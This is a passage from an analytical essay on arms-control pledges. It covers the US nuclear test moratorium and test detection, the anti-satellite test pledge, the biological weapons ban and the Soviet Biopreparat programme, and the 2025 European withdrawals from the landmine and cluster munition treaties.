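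The programme changed the position of the weapons laboratories. Their scientists had been among the most effective opponents of a test ban, since testing was the core of their work. When Clinton adopted the zero-yield standard in August 1995, he promised the laboratories lasting support for stewardship and said he would consider leaving the treaty if they could no longer vouch for the weapons. Their budgets and reputations came to depend on the claim that they could vouch for the weapons without explosive tests. The government requested $4.2 billion for fiscal 2026 for the research account that funds much of this work, $1.1 billion more than the year before.

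The laboratory directors also assess the weapons every year, and Rusten (2026) notes in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that the secretaries of energy and defence have certified annually since 1996 that no test is necessary. A president who claims a technical need to test has to contradict his own experts. Stewardship lowered *G*, the gain from breaking the promise in the earlier inequality, and gave an influential domestic group a reason to defend the promise.

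That defence is limited because the laboratories would receive plenty of money for explosive tests too, and new warhead designs could revive their interest in testing. Brandon Williams, who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that runs the laboratories, also has other priorities. He called the science essential but said it had come "at the expense of production" (Salem, 2026, *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA's 'business as usual'*). Asked in January whether the country should return to testing, he had replied that it was "certainly not my job to agree" with the president (Salem, 2026, *NNSA's Williams*).

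Stewardship also preserves the ability to resume testing, because a real test would use the same people and tunnels. American policy is to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order. Much of that time is needed to meet safety and environmental rules, which the president could waive by declaring a national emergency.

### How to detect a test, and how to hide one

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, producing strong compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces more sideways shaking. Seismologists compare the two kinds of wave to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, and use arrival times at several stations to work out the event's location and depth. A large chemical blast produces much the same seismic waves as a nuclear one, so other stations sample the air for radioactive gases such as xenon,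 which may leak from the test chamber.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but its monitoring network already operates. The network has more than 300 stations and detected all six North Korean tests, according to *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026). The CTBTO, which runs the network, says it can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The Hiroshima bomb was about 30 times that size.

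Size matters because small events disappear among earthquakes and mining blasts. One common formula for tests in hard rock is

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the explosive yield in kilotons, or thousands of tons of TNT. A one-kiloton test produces a magnitude of 4.45.

Latter's 1959 idea, now called *decoupling*, is to reduce the seismic signal by detonating the bomb in a large cavity. In an ordinary test, the bomb sits tight against the rock, and the blast crushes the rock and drives a strong shock into it. In a large cavity, the pressure spreads over a much wider surface. If the cavity is big enough, the walls flex without breaking, and far less energy goes into seismic waves.

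American scientists muffled a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome. A 5.3-kiloton explosion in 1964 had left the cavity, which was about 34 metres across. Two years later they set off a 0.38-kiloton device inside it, and the seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt. With the same reduction, a one-kiloton test would look like a 14-ton test and register at about magnitude 3.1. More than 100,000 earthquakes a year are at least that strong.

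Hiding a test this way is difficult. To hide a one-kiloton test in salt, a country would need a cavity with a radius of roughly 25 metres, and would have to remove some 65,000 cubic metres of material without being detected by satellite. Radioactive gas could still escape. Most specialists doubt that a country could reliably hide more than a kiloton or two, but tests that small are still useful to weapons designers.

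Inspectors could settle many doubtful cases by visiting the site, but the treaty allows such inspections only once it is in force. The United States and China, which are now arguing about a suspected test, are both among the countries holding it up. (In October 2026 Washington was also pressing Beijing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, as Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*, report.)

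### The disputed event of June 2020

On February 6, 2026, the State Department's senior arms control official, Thomas DiNanno, told a conference in Geneva that "China has conducted nuclear explosive tests". He said China had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, had hidden them by decoupling, and had carried one out on June 22, 2020. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 that day. China called the allegations "outright lies".

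The American account is at least arithmetically possible. By the formula above, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to an ordinary test of about 5 tons, though Kimball reports that US officials put the figure at 10 tons. Multiplying by the Mississippi factor of 70 gives between 350 and 700 tons, which matches DiNanno's "hundreds". But by the same calculation, any small tremor could be a secret test.

The CTBTO found two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart and more than 100 kilometres from the edge of the old Chinese test site. Both were far below the size its network can identify. It said that "it is not possible to assess the cause" with confidence from these data alone. American intelligence may have other evidence, such as intercepted messages, but has not published any. The public record is therefore not enough to support the accusation or to deny it confidently. A similar dispute concerns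 Russia, which the United States has accused, in reports since 2019, of past experiments above zero yield.

Such doubts help people who want to resume testing, because other countries cannot disprove them. DiNanno told senators in March 2026 that Russia and China "are testing at yield" and that this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage", according to The Washington Times (2026).

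### What Trump ordered and how Russia responded

Russia had already weakened its formal commitment. In November 2023 Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the test-ban treaty, after both houses of parliament approved it. Officials said they were restoring parity with the United States, which had never ratified. Russia remained a signatory and promised not to test unless the United States did. The withdrawal had no immediate military effect, but it removed a legal obstacle to testing.

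On October 29, 2025, shortly before he met Xi in South Korea, Trump posted that other countries had testing programmes and that he had therefore ordered the Pentagon to test American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". The work, he wrote, would "begin immediately". Putin had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but those were tests of delivery vehicles and involved no nuclear explosion. Trump also gave the order to the wrong department, since the Energy Department is the one that tests warheads, as Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*.

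Officials then gave conflicting explanations. Within days, the energy secretary said the order meant system tests and "non-critical" tests, without nuclear explosions. When CBS asked Trump about underground detonations, he replied that "we're going to test nuclear weapons like other countries do". The admiral he had nominated to command American nuclear forces told a Senate hearing that neither Russia nor China had conducted an explosive test, while the CIA director said both had tested. That autumn the United States also voted against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty for the first time, and was the only country to do so, with 168 in favour.

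Putin responded in early November by ordering officials to draw up options for resuming tests. His spokesman said Russia would keep its moratorium unless the United States tested.

The American order has led to planning, but there is no sign of a nuclear explosion. DiNanno told the Senate in March 2026 that the energy and defence departments had orders to test on an equal basis, that assessments were under way, and that no decision had been made to go ahead. Kimball cites an internal NNSA document from February that sets the end of 2028 as the deadline to "execute the President's directive" but does not specify what that involves. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball said in September that the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing that year, but he believed the White House was still exploring its options.

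On September 24, 2026, the thirtieth anniversary of the treaty's opening for signature, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova responded to American statements about test preparations. She called Trump's order "not just words, but a direct threat to the existing moratorium", according to *Rusia ante preparativos de EE.UU. para ensayos nucleares* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español. She also said Russia was keeping its own moratorium and repeated Putin's warning that it would respond to an American test.

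Six days later, a chemical rather than nuclear explosion took place in a Nevada tunnel. NNSA (2026) said the purpose was to get better at detecting decoupled tests of the kind it accuses China of conducting. Russia has questioned similar American experiments before, and because no foreign observers were on site, it has to rely on NNSA's account of what happened.

On October 9 Kimball told a meeting at the United Nations that no state was openly violating the treaty. The last confirmed nuclear explosion was North Korea's in September 2017, and the last American one was in September 1992.

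Both promises are now conditional. Russia will test if the United States does, and the United States says it will do what its rivals do. This would be fairly stable if everyone agreed on who had tested, but American officials say that Russia and China already have, so by their account the condition for American testing is met. The United States may also choose a smaller test than the traditional kind. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*, reports that some Republican Senate offices considered a proposal to prepare for "extremely low-yield" explosions. Such a test would break the zero-yield standard, but foreign seismometers might miss it.

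Congress has not recovered the role it had in 1992. The Senate Armed Services Committee took up no amendments on testing when it drafted the 2027 defence bill. In the House, Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, proposed requiring 180 days' notice and a joint resolution with two-thirds support in the Senate. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Horsford, 2026) would remove the weakness of the old law, under which a foreign test lifted the ban by itself. Under the amendment, a foreign test would only allow the president to ask Congress for permission.

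### The anti-satellite pledge

In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from Earth to hit a satellite. Five months earlier Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter.

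Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia and France were among the first to make the same promise. By the end of 2023, 37 countries had made it, including every EU member. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9. The three countries besides the United States that had destroyed satellites with missiles stayed out, with Russia and China voting against and India abstaining. Such a test is attractive to a nationalist leader, and Narendra Modi announced India's on national television in March 2019, two weeks before voting began in a general election.

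The United States gave up little by making its anti-satellite test pledge. It had already shown in 2008 that a ship-launched interceptor could hit a satellite, and it could keep practising against ballistic targets or empty points in space. It kept the missiles and did not promise to refrain from using them in wartime. It also owned or relied on more satellites than any other country, so it had the most to lose from debris. Most of the other countries that joined had no anti-satellite missile to test.

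A breach would also be hard to hide, because a missile that destroys a satellite leaves debris in orbit. Radars in several countries would detect the debris within hours, and satellite companies would complain about it for years. Detecting a breach requires no inspectors, and a violator has no equivalent of decoupling to conceal the test.

The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the 2022 pledge, and no country is publicly known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since Russia did in 2021. But the pledge is a policy statement that a president can drop without Congress, and its wording is narrow. The Pentagon is now developing interceptors that would orbit the Earth and shoot down missiles, and in June 2026 the Senate committee voted 18 to 9 against taking back money for them, as Liang reports. Such an interceptor could probably hit a satellite too. Testing one against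 a satellite would fall outside the pledge because the interceptor would start from orbit, even if the test left just as much debris.

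## The renunciation of biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins, the poisons that some organisms make. A programme to build them can look from outside like a vaccine factory, whereas a missile that destroys a satellite leaves debris that other countries can track. The United States gave up biological weapons by presidential statement in 1969, and from 1975 a treaty bound both superpowers not to have them. The American programme ended, with one small lapse. The Soviet Union secretly built the largest such programme in history while remaining a party to the treaty.

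### Nixon's decision

By 1969 the US Army had been developing biological weapons for more than 25 years. It did research at Fort Detrick in Maryland and produced agents such as anthrax at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. Chemical weapons got more public attention than biological ones. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died after a nerve agent test in Utah, and in July 1969 nerve agent leaked at an American base on Okinawa. American forces in Vietnam were also using tear gas and herbicides, which many governments considered a breach of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the United States had signed but not ratified it.

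Defense Secretary Melvin Laird recommended an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons, and President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, backed a study of the whole policy, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of declassified records. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep a biological option, but Laird and the president's scientific advisers saw little use for one. Sunlight kills many germs, infected soldiers take days to fall ill, and a change of wind can carry the germs back to the army that released them. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons anyway.

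The weapons had some military value, however. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the American programme had "finally reached fruition" when Nixon ended it. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that a single aircraft could infect people across a very large area. Biological weapons were of marginal value mainly to countries that already had nuclear ones. A poorer country might use them as a cheap substitute, so Washington had a reason to discourage everyone from developing them.

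On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would "renounce the use of any form of deadly biological weapons" and limit its research to defence. He said in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969) that he had just met congressional leaders, but Congress did not vote on the decision. The formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian), separated biological from chemical weapons and kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation.

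The announcement came ten days after one of the largest antiwar marches in Washington's history. It allowed Nixon to take a popular step towards disarmament without giving up anything his forces were using in Vietnam, since he exempted tear gas and herbicides. (As a veteran anti-communist, he also had the advantage that hawks enjoy in arms control.)

The Army then tried to keep toxins, arguing that they are chemicals and cannot multiply or spread from person to person. But it made them by growing bacteria, so keeping them would have meant still running what looked like a germ weapons plant at Pine Bluff. Nixon renounced toxins too in February 1970. The Army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973. In 1975 Senate investigators found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and some cobra venom despite the president's order.

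### From a statement to a criminal law

Another president could have restarted the programme with a memorandum of his own, but later steps made this harder. Nixon turned much of Fort Detrick over to cancer research. Byron (2012) counts this among the decision's benefits in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a Nixon Foundation article. Part of Pine Bluff became a toxicology laboratory for the Food and Drug Administration. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would have needed new factories and staff, and would have had to take buildings from civilian agencies with supporters in Congress.

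The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans the development, production and possession of biological agents and toxins unless their type and quantity suit a peaceful or protective purpose. A laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, but not a tonne of it for bombs. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' report *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the criterion covers even undiscovered pathogens.

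Nixon sent the Biological Weapons Convention to the Senate in August 1972. A dispute over whether the Geneva Protocol banned tear gas and herbicides delayed it there for more than two years. Senators approved both treaties in December 1974, after President Gerald Ford agreed to limit the use of those chemicals in war. The convention took effect in March 1975. A state can leave with three months' notice, and an American president could probably give that notice without asking Congress.

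The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which George H.W. Bush signed in May 1990, made it a federal crime to develop or possess biological weapons, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. If a president withdrew from the convention, the law would remain in force, and scientists who obeyed an order to make biological weapons would risk prosecution. Nixon's pledge therefore has stronger legal protection than the American halt in nuclear testing.

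### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union signed the convention on the day it opened for signature and became one of its three official custodians, with Britain and the United States. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made real vaccines and medicines while developing weapons for the military. Biopreparat's scientists developed strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said it employed more than 30,000 people and that one plant in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a war.

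Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation. His superiors still wanted a report confirming a secret American programme. The United States had destroyed its weapons and converted its factories, but this had not convinced the people running the Soviet programme that it was keeping its pledge.

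In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took away hospital records. Two local pathologists hid tissue samples, which later showed that victims had inhaled the spores. The American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had at first found the meat story plausible, took a team to the city in 1992. They worked out where the victims had been on April 2 and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Livestock had died farther along the same line.

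American officials suspected a leak by 1980, but they did not learn the scale of the programme until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private and said little in public, because they did not want to weaken a Soviet leader who was ending the Cold War. Soviet officials allowed visits to four sites in January 1991 but denied that the work was offensive. Alibek defected to the United States in 1992.

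In the earlier inequality, the penalty at home (*D*) was almost zero for the Soviet leadership, because Soviet citizens did not know about the programme. The penalty abroad (*F*) also stayed small after discovery, because the governments that could have imposed it had other priorities. A leader who expects rivals to keep quiet about a violation has less to fear from being caught.

Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had continued its offensive programme after joining the convention. He banned further work by decree that April and acknowledged in May that the military had caused the outbreak. The change of regime that ended Brezhnev's no-first-use promise thus moved Russia closer to complying with the convention, at least for a time.

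### Why there are no inspections

The convention's negotiators left out inspections partly because the Soviet Union regarded foreign inspectors as spies. The United States did not insist on them, since it had already given up biological weapons and thought its nuclear arsenal would deter their use. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia inherited the Soviet Union's veto.

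Verification would have been difficult in any case. The tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a government can destroy a stockpile before inspectors arrive and regrow it from a small sample. Lewis (2026) notes in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that restrictions on breweries were even considered in early efforts, because their equipment can produce biological weapons.

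In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their sites to one another, an arrangement known as the Trilateral Process. Teams visited civilian sites in all three countries in 1993 and 1994. Russia insisted on seeing American pharmaceutical plants, including some owned by Pfizer, but kept its own military biological laboratories closed. The talks gradually ended in the mid-1990s without settling whether the Russian military had stopped its biological weapons programme.

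A larger group of states spent six years negotiating a protocol to add verification to the convention. The 2001 draft would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories, accept routine visits and submit to investigations of suspected violations. The George W. Bush administration rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat but could expose companies' trade secrets and American defensive research. Industry had lobbied hard over trade secrets. The objection that inspectors would miss cheating was reasonable, because a short visit to a dual-use plant proves little. But rejecting the protocol also left other governments with no better way to check the United States.

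Some American defensive work came close to what the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live agents, and that the Pentagon planned to make a vaccine-resistant form of anthrax. Officials said the aim was to understand the threat. An outsider who knew only about the experiments could easily have suspected an offensive programme.

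### Trump's verification proposal

On September 23, 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise after more than two decades of American resistance to verification. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the treaty's members to spend less time on the details of the proposal and use the political opening.

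Few details were available to analyse. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on a disarmament blog, found no fact sheet and no American working paper for the treaty meetings that December. Instead, Thomas DiNanno of the State Department spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva on December 15. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion. DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their yearly declarations and flag worrying research, but he did not mention AI when he discussed verification at the end.

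American diplomats have since been cautious about verification itself. In February 2026 they proposed that a future working group on verification look only at the articles that ban the weapons and require their destruction, and many delegations objected. In August they questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in recent sessions, so the Americans were not the main obstacle to the wider talks. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), which summarises the main issues in Trump's next General Assembly speech, covers AI but not biological weapons.

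By the end of August, with five working days left, negotiators had agreed at least provisionally on 93.5 percent of a report on strengthening the convention. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes an Italian ambassador's warning that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Even a deal would only set up another group to discuss verification. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that when the last session opened on December 7, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance. Software could help analysts sift evidence, but states are not yet required to supply it.

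### How close is the parallel with military AI?

Military AI is also dual-use and easy to hide. The software that lets a delivery drone recognise a building can help an armed drone recognise a target. Biopreparat needed fermentation tanks, test ranges and tens of thousands of employees, and foreign governments still took some 15 years to learn how large it was. A secret programme to remove human approval from existing drones could involve far fewer people. It might be harder to conceal in wartime, though, because an enemy can recover and examine crashed drones.

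The bigger difference between biological weapons and military AI is their military value. Lewis describes biological weapons as easy to make but hard to use, whereas commanders want autonomous drones because they expect to use them. Nixon gave up a weapon for which his country had a substitute. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported that the United States was expected in November 2026 to oppose even starting negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. A promise not to let a machine launch nuclear weapons is closer to Nixon's decision, because few leaders seem to want that capability. But Soviet leaders thought biological weapons were worth a huge secret programme when American leaders did not, so a government should not assume that its rivals agree with it about which weapons are useless.

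The discovery of Biopreparat did not revive the American offensive programme, although opponents of restraint often argue that one country's cheating forces others to follow. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violating the biological ban and spent more on defences against germs, but did not resume making biological weapons. In 1987 it resumed making chemical weapons after an 18-year halt, citing the Soviet stockpile. No treaty yet banned producing chemical weapons, but the United States had also kept a chemical arsenal, and its military valued chemical weapons more than biological ones, so the biological ban alone does not explain the difference.

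Later scares also led to spending on defence. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five Americans (National Security Archive, 2001), and Congress put billions of dollars into vaccines and detection. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at Fort Detrick. The United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, and The Washington Times (2025) reports American concerns about Chinese research on toxins. In 2026 fear of AI-assisted attacks prompted the Trump administration to rebuild biosecurity work it had earlier cut, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*.

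Vaccines protect people whether or not their country has biological weapons, and American leaders could threaten nuclear retaliation against a biological attack. An army facing a swarm of autonomous drones has fewer alternatives. Jamming and guns may stop some of the drones, but if human operators react too slowly to stop the rest, the army's commanders will probably ask for autonomous weapons of their own.

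## The landmine and cluster munition bans and the withdrawals of 2025

Commanders had little use for germ weapons, but many armies still relied on landmines when most governments agreed to ban them in 1997. A landmine is cheap, needs no crew, and slows attackers, who must check the ground in front of them. It also stays dangerous for decades, and most of the people it kills and injures are civilians. In 2025 five European countries that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving the ban. They did so lawfully and by large parliamentary majorities. In Latvia and Lithuania, the few dissenters came mostly from populist parties.

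### What the two treaties forbid

Members of the United Nations' *Ottawa Convention* (1997), also called the Mine Ban Treaty, promise never "under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. Each member has four years to destroy its stocks and ten years to clear its minefields, though the other members can extend the clearance deadline. A member may keep a few mines to train deminers. Unlike the biological weapons treaty, the convention lets members vote to send up to nine experts to investigate a suspected breach.

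The landmine ban covers any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It therefore allows mines meant for vehicles and mines that explode only when a watching soldier presses a switch. A promise to keep a human in the loop rests on a similar distinction, since a legal antipersonnel device needs someone to decide to set it off.

The United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) has almost the same prohibitions as the landmine treaty. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives, and those that fail to go off can kill people years later, much as landmines do. Members have eight years to destroy their stocks. The treaty exempts a munition with fewer than ten explosives if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic systems to destroy or disable it if it fails.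 Governments wanted to spare weapons that were less likely to hit a wide area or leave duds behind. Negotiators therefore accepted some weapons partly because they find their own targets, the feature that campaigners against autonomous weapons object to.

### How a state leaves

Both treaties have the same withdrawal clause. A government must notify the other members, the UN secretary-general and the Security Council, and explain its reasons in full. The other members do not vote on whether the reasons are good enough. The withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the country is at war at that point, when the war ends. Neither treaty allows reservations, which are exceptions that a state claims for itself when it joins.

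The wartime rule makes it harder to drop the ban just when mines are most tempting, but it also gives a government that expects a war a reason to leave early. Delval and Rogers (2026) argue in *Legality and Reality*, a brief for an Estonian think tank, that this happened in 2025. The governments on Russia's border saw that Ukraine was at war and unable to withdraw, so they left while they still could. Without the rule, some of them might have stayed in the treaty and waited to see whether Russia attacked, although they would still have needed time to buy mines and train soldiers to lay them.

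### Six exits from two treaties

Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munition ban, on March 6, 2025, after its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined it.

Lithuania also led the move to leave the landmine ban. *Leaving Ottawa* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by the Lithuanian law professor Justinas Žilinskas, says that Lithuania's defence ministry raised the idea early in 2025 and that the government then consulted allies and neighbours for about two months. On March 18 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal. Finland's prime minister announced on April 1 that his government would prepare to leave as well.

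| Country | Vote in parliament, 2025 | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | April 16: 66 to 14, 2 abstentions | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Lithuania | May 8: 107 to 0, 3 abstentions | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Estonia | June 4: 81 of 101 members in favour | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | June 19: 157 to 18 | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
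| Poland | June 25: large majority in favour | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

In Latvia, all 14 votes against withdrawal came from two parties, For Stability and Latvia First, according to The Baltic Times' *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Both are populist, and For Stability draws much of its support from Russian speakers. LRT's *Lithuanian parliament votes overwhelmingly to leave landmine ban treaty* (2025) identifies the three Lithuanians who abstained as two members of Nemunas Dawn, a nationalist party, and one from the Farmers and Greens Union. The leader of Nemunas Dawn was in the building but did not vote. Žilinskas says the abstainers were known for opposing higher defence spending and argued only that mines don't work well, without raising the danger to civilians.

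Sytas (2025), *Estonian parliament votes to withdraw from landmines treaty*, and Newsday's report from Helsinki also describe majorities far too large to have come from one side of politics. Finland's nationalist Finns Party opposed the ban when the country joined it in 2012, but for more than a decade it could not persuade parliament to leave.

Evidence on public opinion is thinner. Žilinskas thinks Lithuanians broadly agreed with the decision, because doubts in the press and on social media never grew into a public debate. Nobody asked the defence ministry's commission on the laws of war for its opinion on either treaty. In Finland, a group of lawmakers and former officials started a citizens' initiative for withdrawal in November 2024. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual report of the main campaign against mines, reports that more than 80,000 people across Europe signed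 a petition asking the five governments not to withdraw. This suggests that voters accepted the withdrawals, but it is weak evidence that they demanded them.

### A changed threat or nationalist politics?

The military argument for mines comes mostly from the war in Ukraine. In 2023 dense Russian minefields helped stop a Ukrainian counteroffensive by slowing its units and exposing them to artillery and drones. The Baltic states are building a defensive belt up to 50 kilometres deep along their borders with Russia and Belarus. Delval and Rogers report that these states plan to lay antipersonnel mines there only if fighting begins. Mines would steer attackers towards places where defenders can concentrate their fire. The announcement itself may help deter Russia, since its planners now have to allow for minefields.

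However, the armed forces of three of these countries had recently said they could do without antipersonnel mines, according to statements collected by ICBL-CMC. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, that they did not regard the mines as a critical capability. Latvia's military advised against withdrawal in January 2024. Its commander said that more modern weapons could do the same job, that mines were ineffective against mechanised infantry, and that soldiers would have to watch a peacetime minefield around the clock. In December 2024, the commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to withdraw. Three months later, his defence minister recommended withdrawal.

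The governments' falling confidence in American help explains the timing better than Russia's strength, which did not grow much in those three months. Žilinskas gives doubt about American help as one of Lithuania's two main reasons, along with assessments that Russia could attack a neighbouring NATO member within two to five years. Donald Trump had returned to office in January 2025, and Lithuania's defence plans had relied heavily on allied forces. A country that may have to fight alone for longer has more use for a cheap weapon that helps it hold ground without many soldiers.

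Neighbours also made the decision easier for one another. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, told reporters that his country had made its decision and then looked for partners. Once four defence ministers had signed a joint statement, a government that stayed in the treaty would have had to explain why it was refusing a weapon its neighbours considered necessary. But Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty and was among the governments that publicly expressed concern about the withdrawals.

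This looks much more like a response to fear of Russia, heightened by doubts about an ally, than like nationalist politics. No candidate had to campaign against the ban, and the parties that usually support international law voted to leave it. In the earlier inequality, the gain from dropping the pledge (*G*) had risen and the penalty at home (*D*) was close to zero. Governments may also give little warning before they withdraw. In October 2024, Finland and the other Nordic countries jointly reaffirmed their commitment to the ban at the United Nations. Less than six months later, Finland's prime minister announced the plan to leave.

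### The case against leaving

Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that the withdrawals needlessly endanger civilians. Supporters of withdrawal answer that modern mines can destroy themselves after a set time. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, rejects the idea of a safe mine and warned in June 2025 that the global consensus against these weapons was "starting to fracture". Even Delval and Rogers, who are sympathetic to the five governments, accept that technical failures mean the danger cannot be removed completely.

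In 2024, civilians made up 90 percent of the recorded casualties whose status was known. That figure also covers improvised mines and unexploded shells, and many of the casualties were in countries such as Myanmar and Syria, so it is a poor guide to the danger civilians would face from a mapped and fenced Finnish minefield. But maps soon become useless if the front line moves back and forth, or if artillery and drones scatter the mines. The campaigners' best evidence is probably the earlier advice of the Latvian, Estonian and Finnish commanders, who had no humanitarian reason to play down the value of mines.

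Critics also worry about the precedent. A group of African states said at a treaty meeting in June 2025 that withdrawals undermine confidence that the convention will last. If members leave as soon as war seems likely, the ban mainly restrains countries that don't expect to fight. The Delegation of Estonia (2025) called its country's decision "a limited and proportionate response" to an acute threat, but any government with a dangerous neighbour could make the same argument.

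The five governments faced only minor consequences abroad. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the treaty's members expressed "regret" in the final report of their annual meeting in December 2025. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak. Canada, which had led the campaign for the treaty in the 1990s and has troops in Latvia, regretted the withdrawals but blamed them on Russia. There is no sign that any member reduced its military cooperation with the five.

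### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine, which joined the landmine ban in 2005, had no lawful way to leave it in 2025 because it was at war. On July 18, 2025, it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation. According to an explanatory note to the Ukrainian law, the suspension would last until the war with Russia ended.

The Ukrainian government relied on a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that sometimes lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change in the circumstances that led it to agree. Ukraine argued that it had joined the ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine, and that Russia's invasion had removed the basis of its consent.

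The main objection to Ukraine's argument is that the Ottawa Convention exists to restrain armies at war, so a war can hardly count as an unforeseen circumstance. The treaty applies "under any circumstances" and has no exception for victims of aggression. Article 73 of the Vienna Convention provides only that the Vienna Convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, so ICBL-CMC overstates it in claiming that it rules out Ukraine's argument during armed conflict. The main objection is strong enough by itself, and Delval and Rogers also find Ukraine's position difficult to defend. At the December 2025 meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, the other members declared that the Ottawa Convention does not allow suspension.

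Ukraine's compliance had been poor for years. It missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its Soviet stocks, and ICBL-CMC found growing signs in 2024 and 2025 that its forces were using antipersonnel mines, though the scale was unclear. The pledge formally survives because the other members still consider Ukraine bound by it, but it did not stop an army fighting for its country's survival from using mines. It could still matter after the war, when Ukraine will have to clear the mines and destroy any left in storage.

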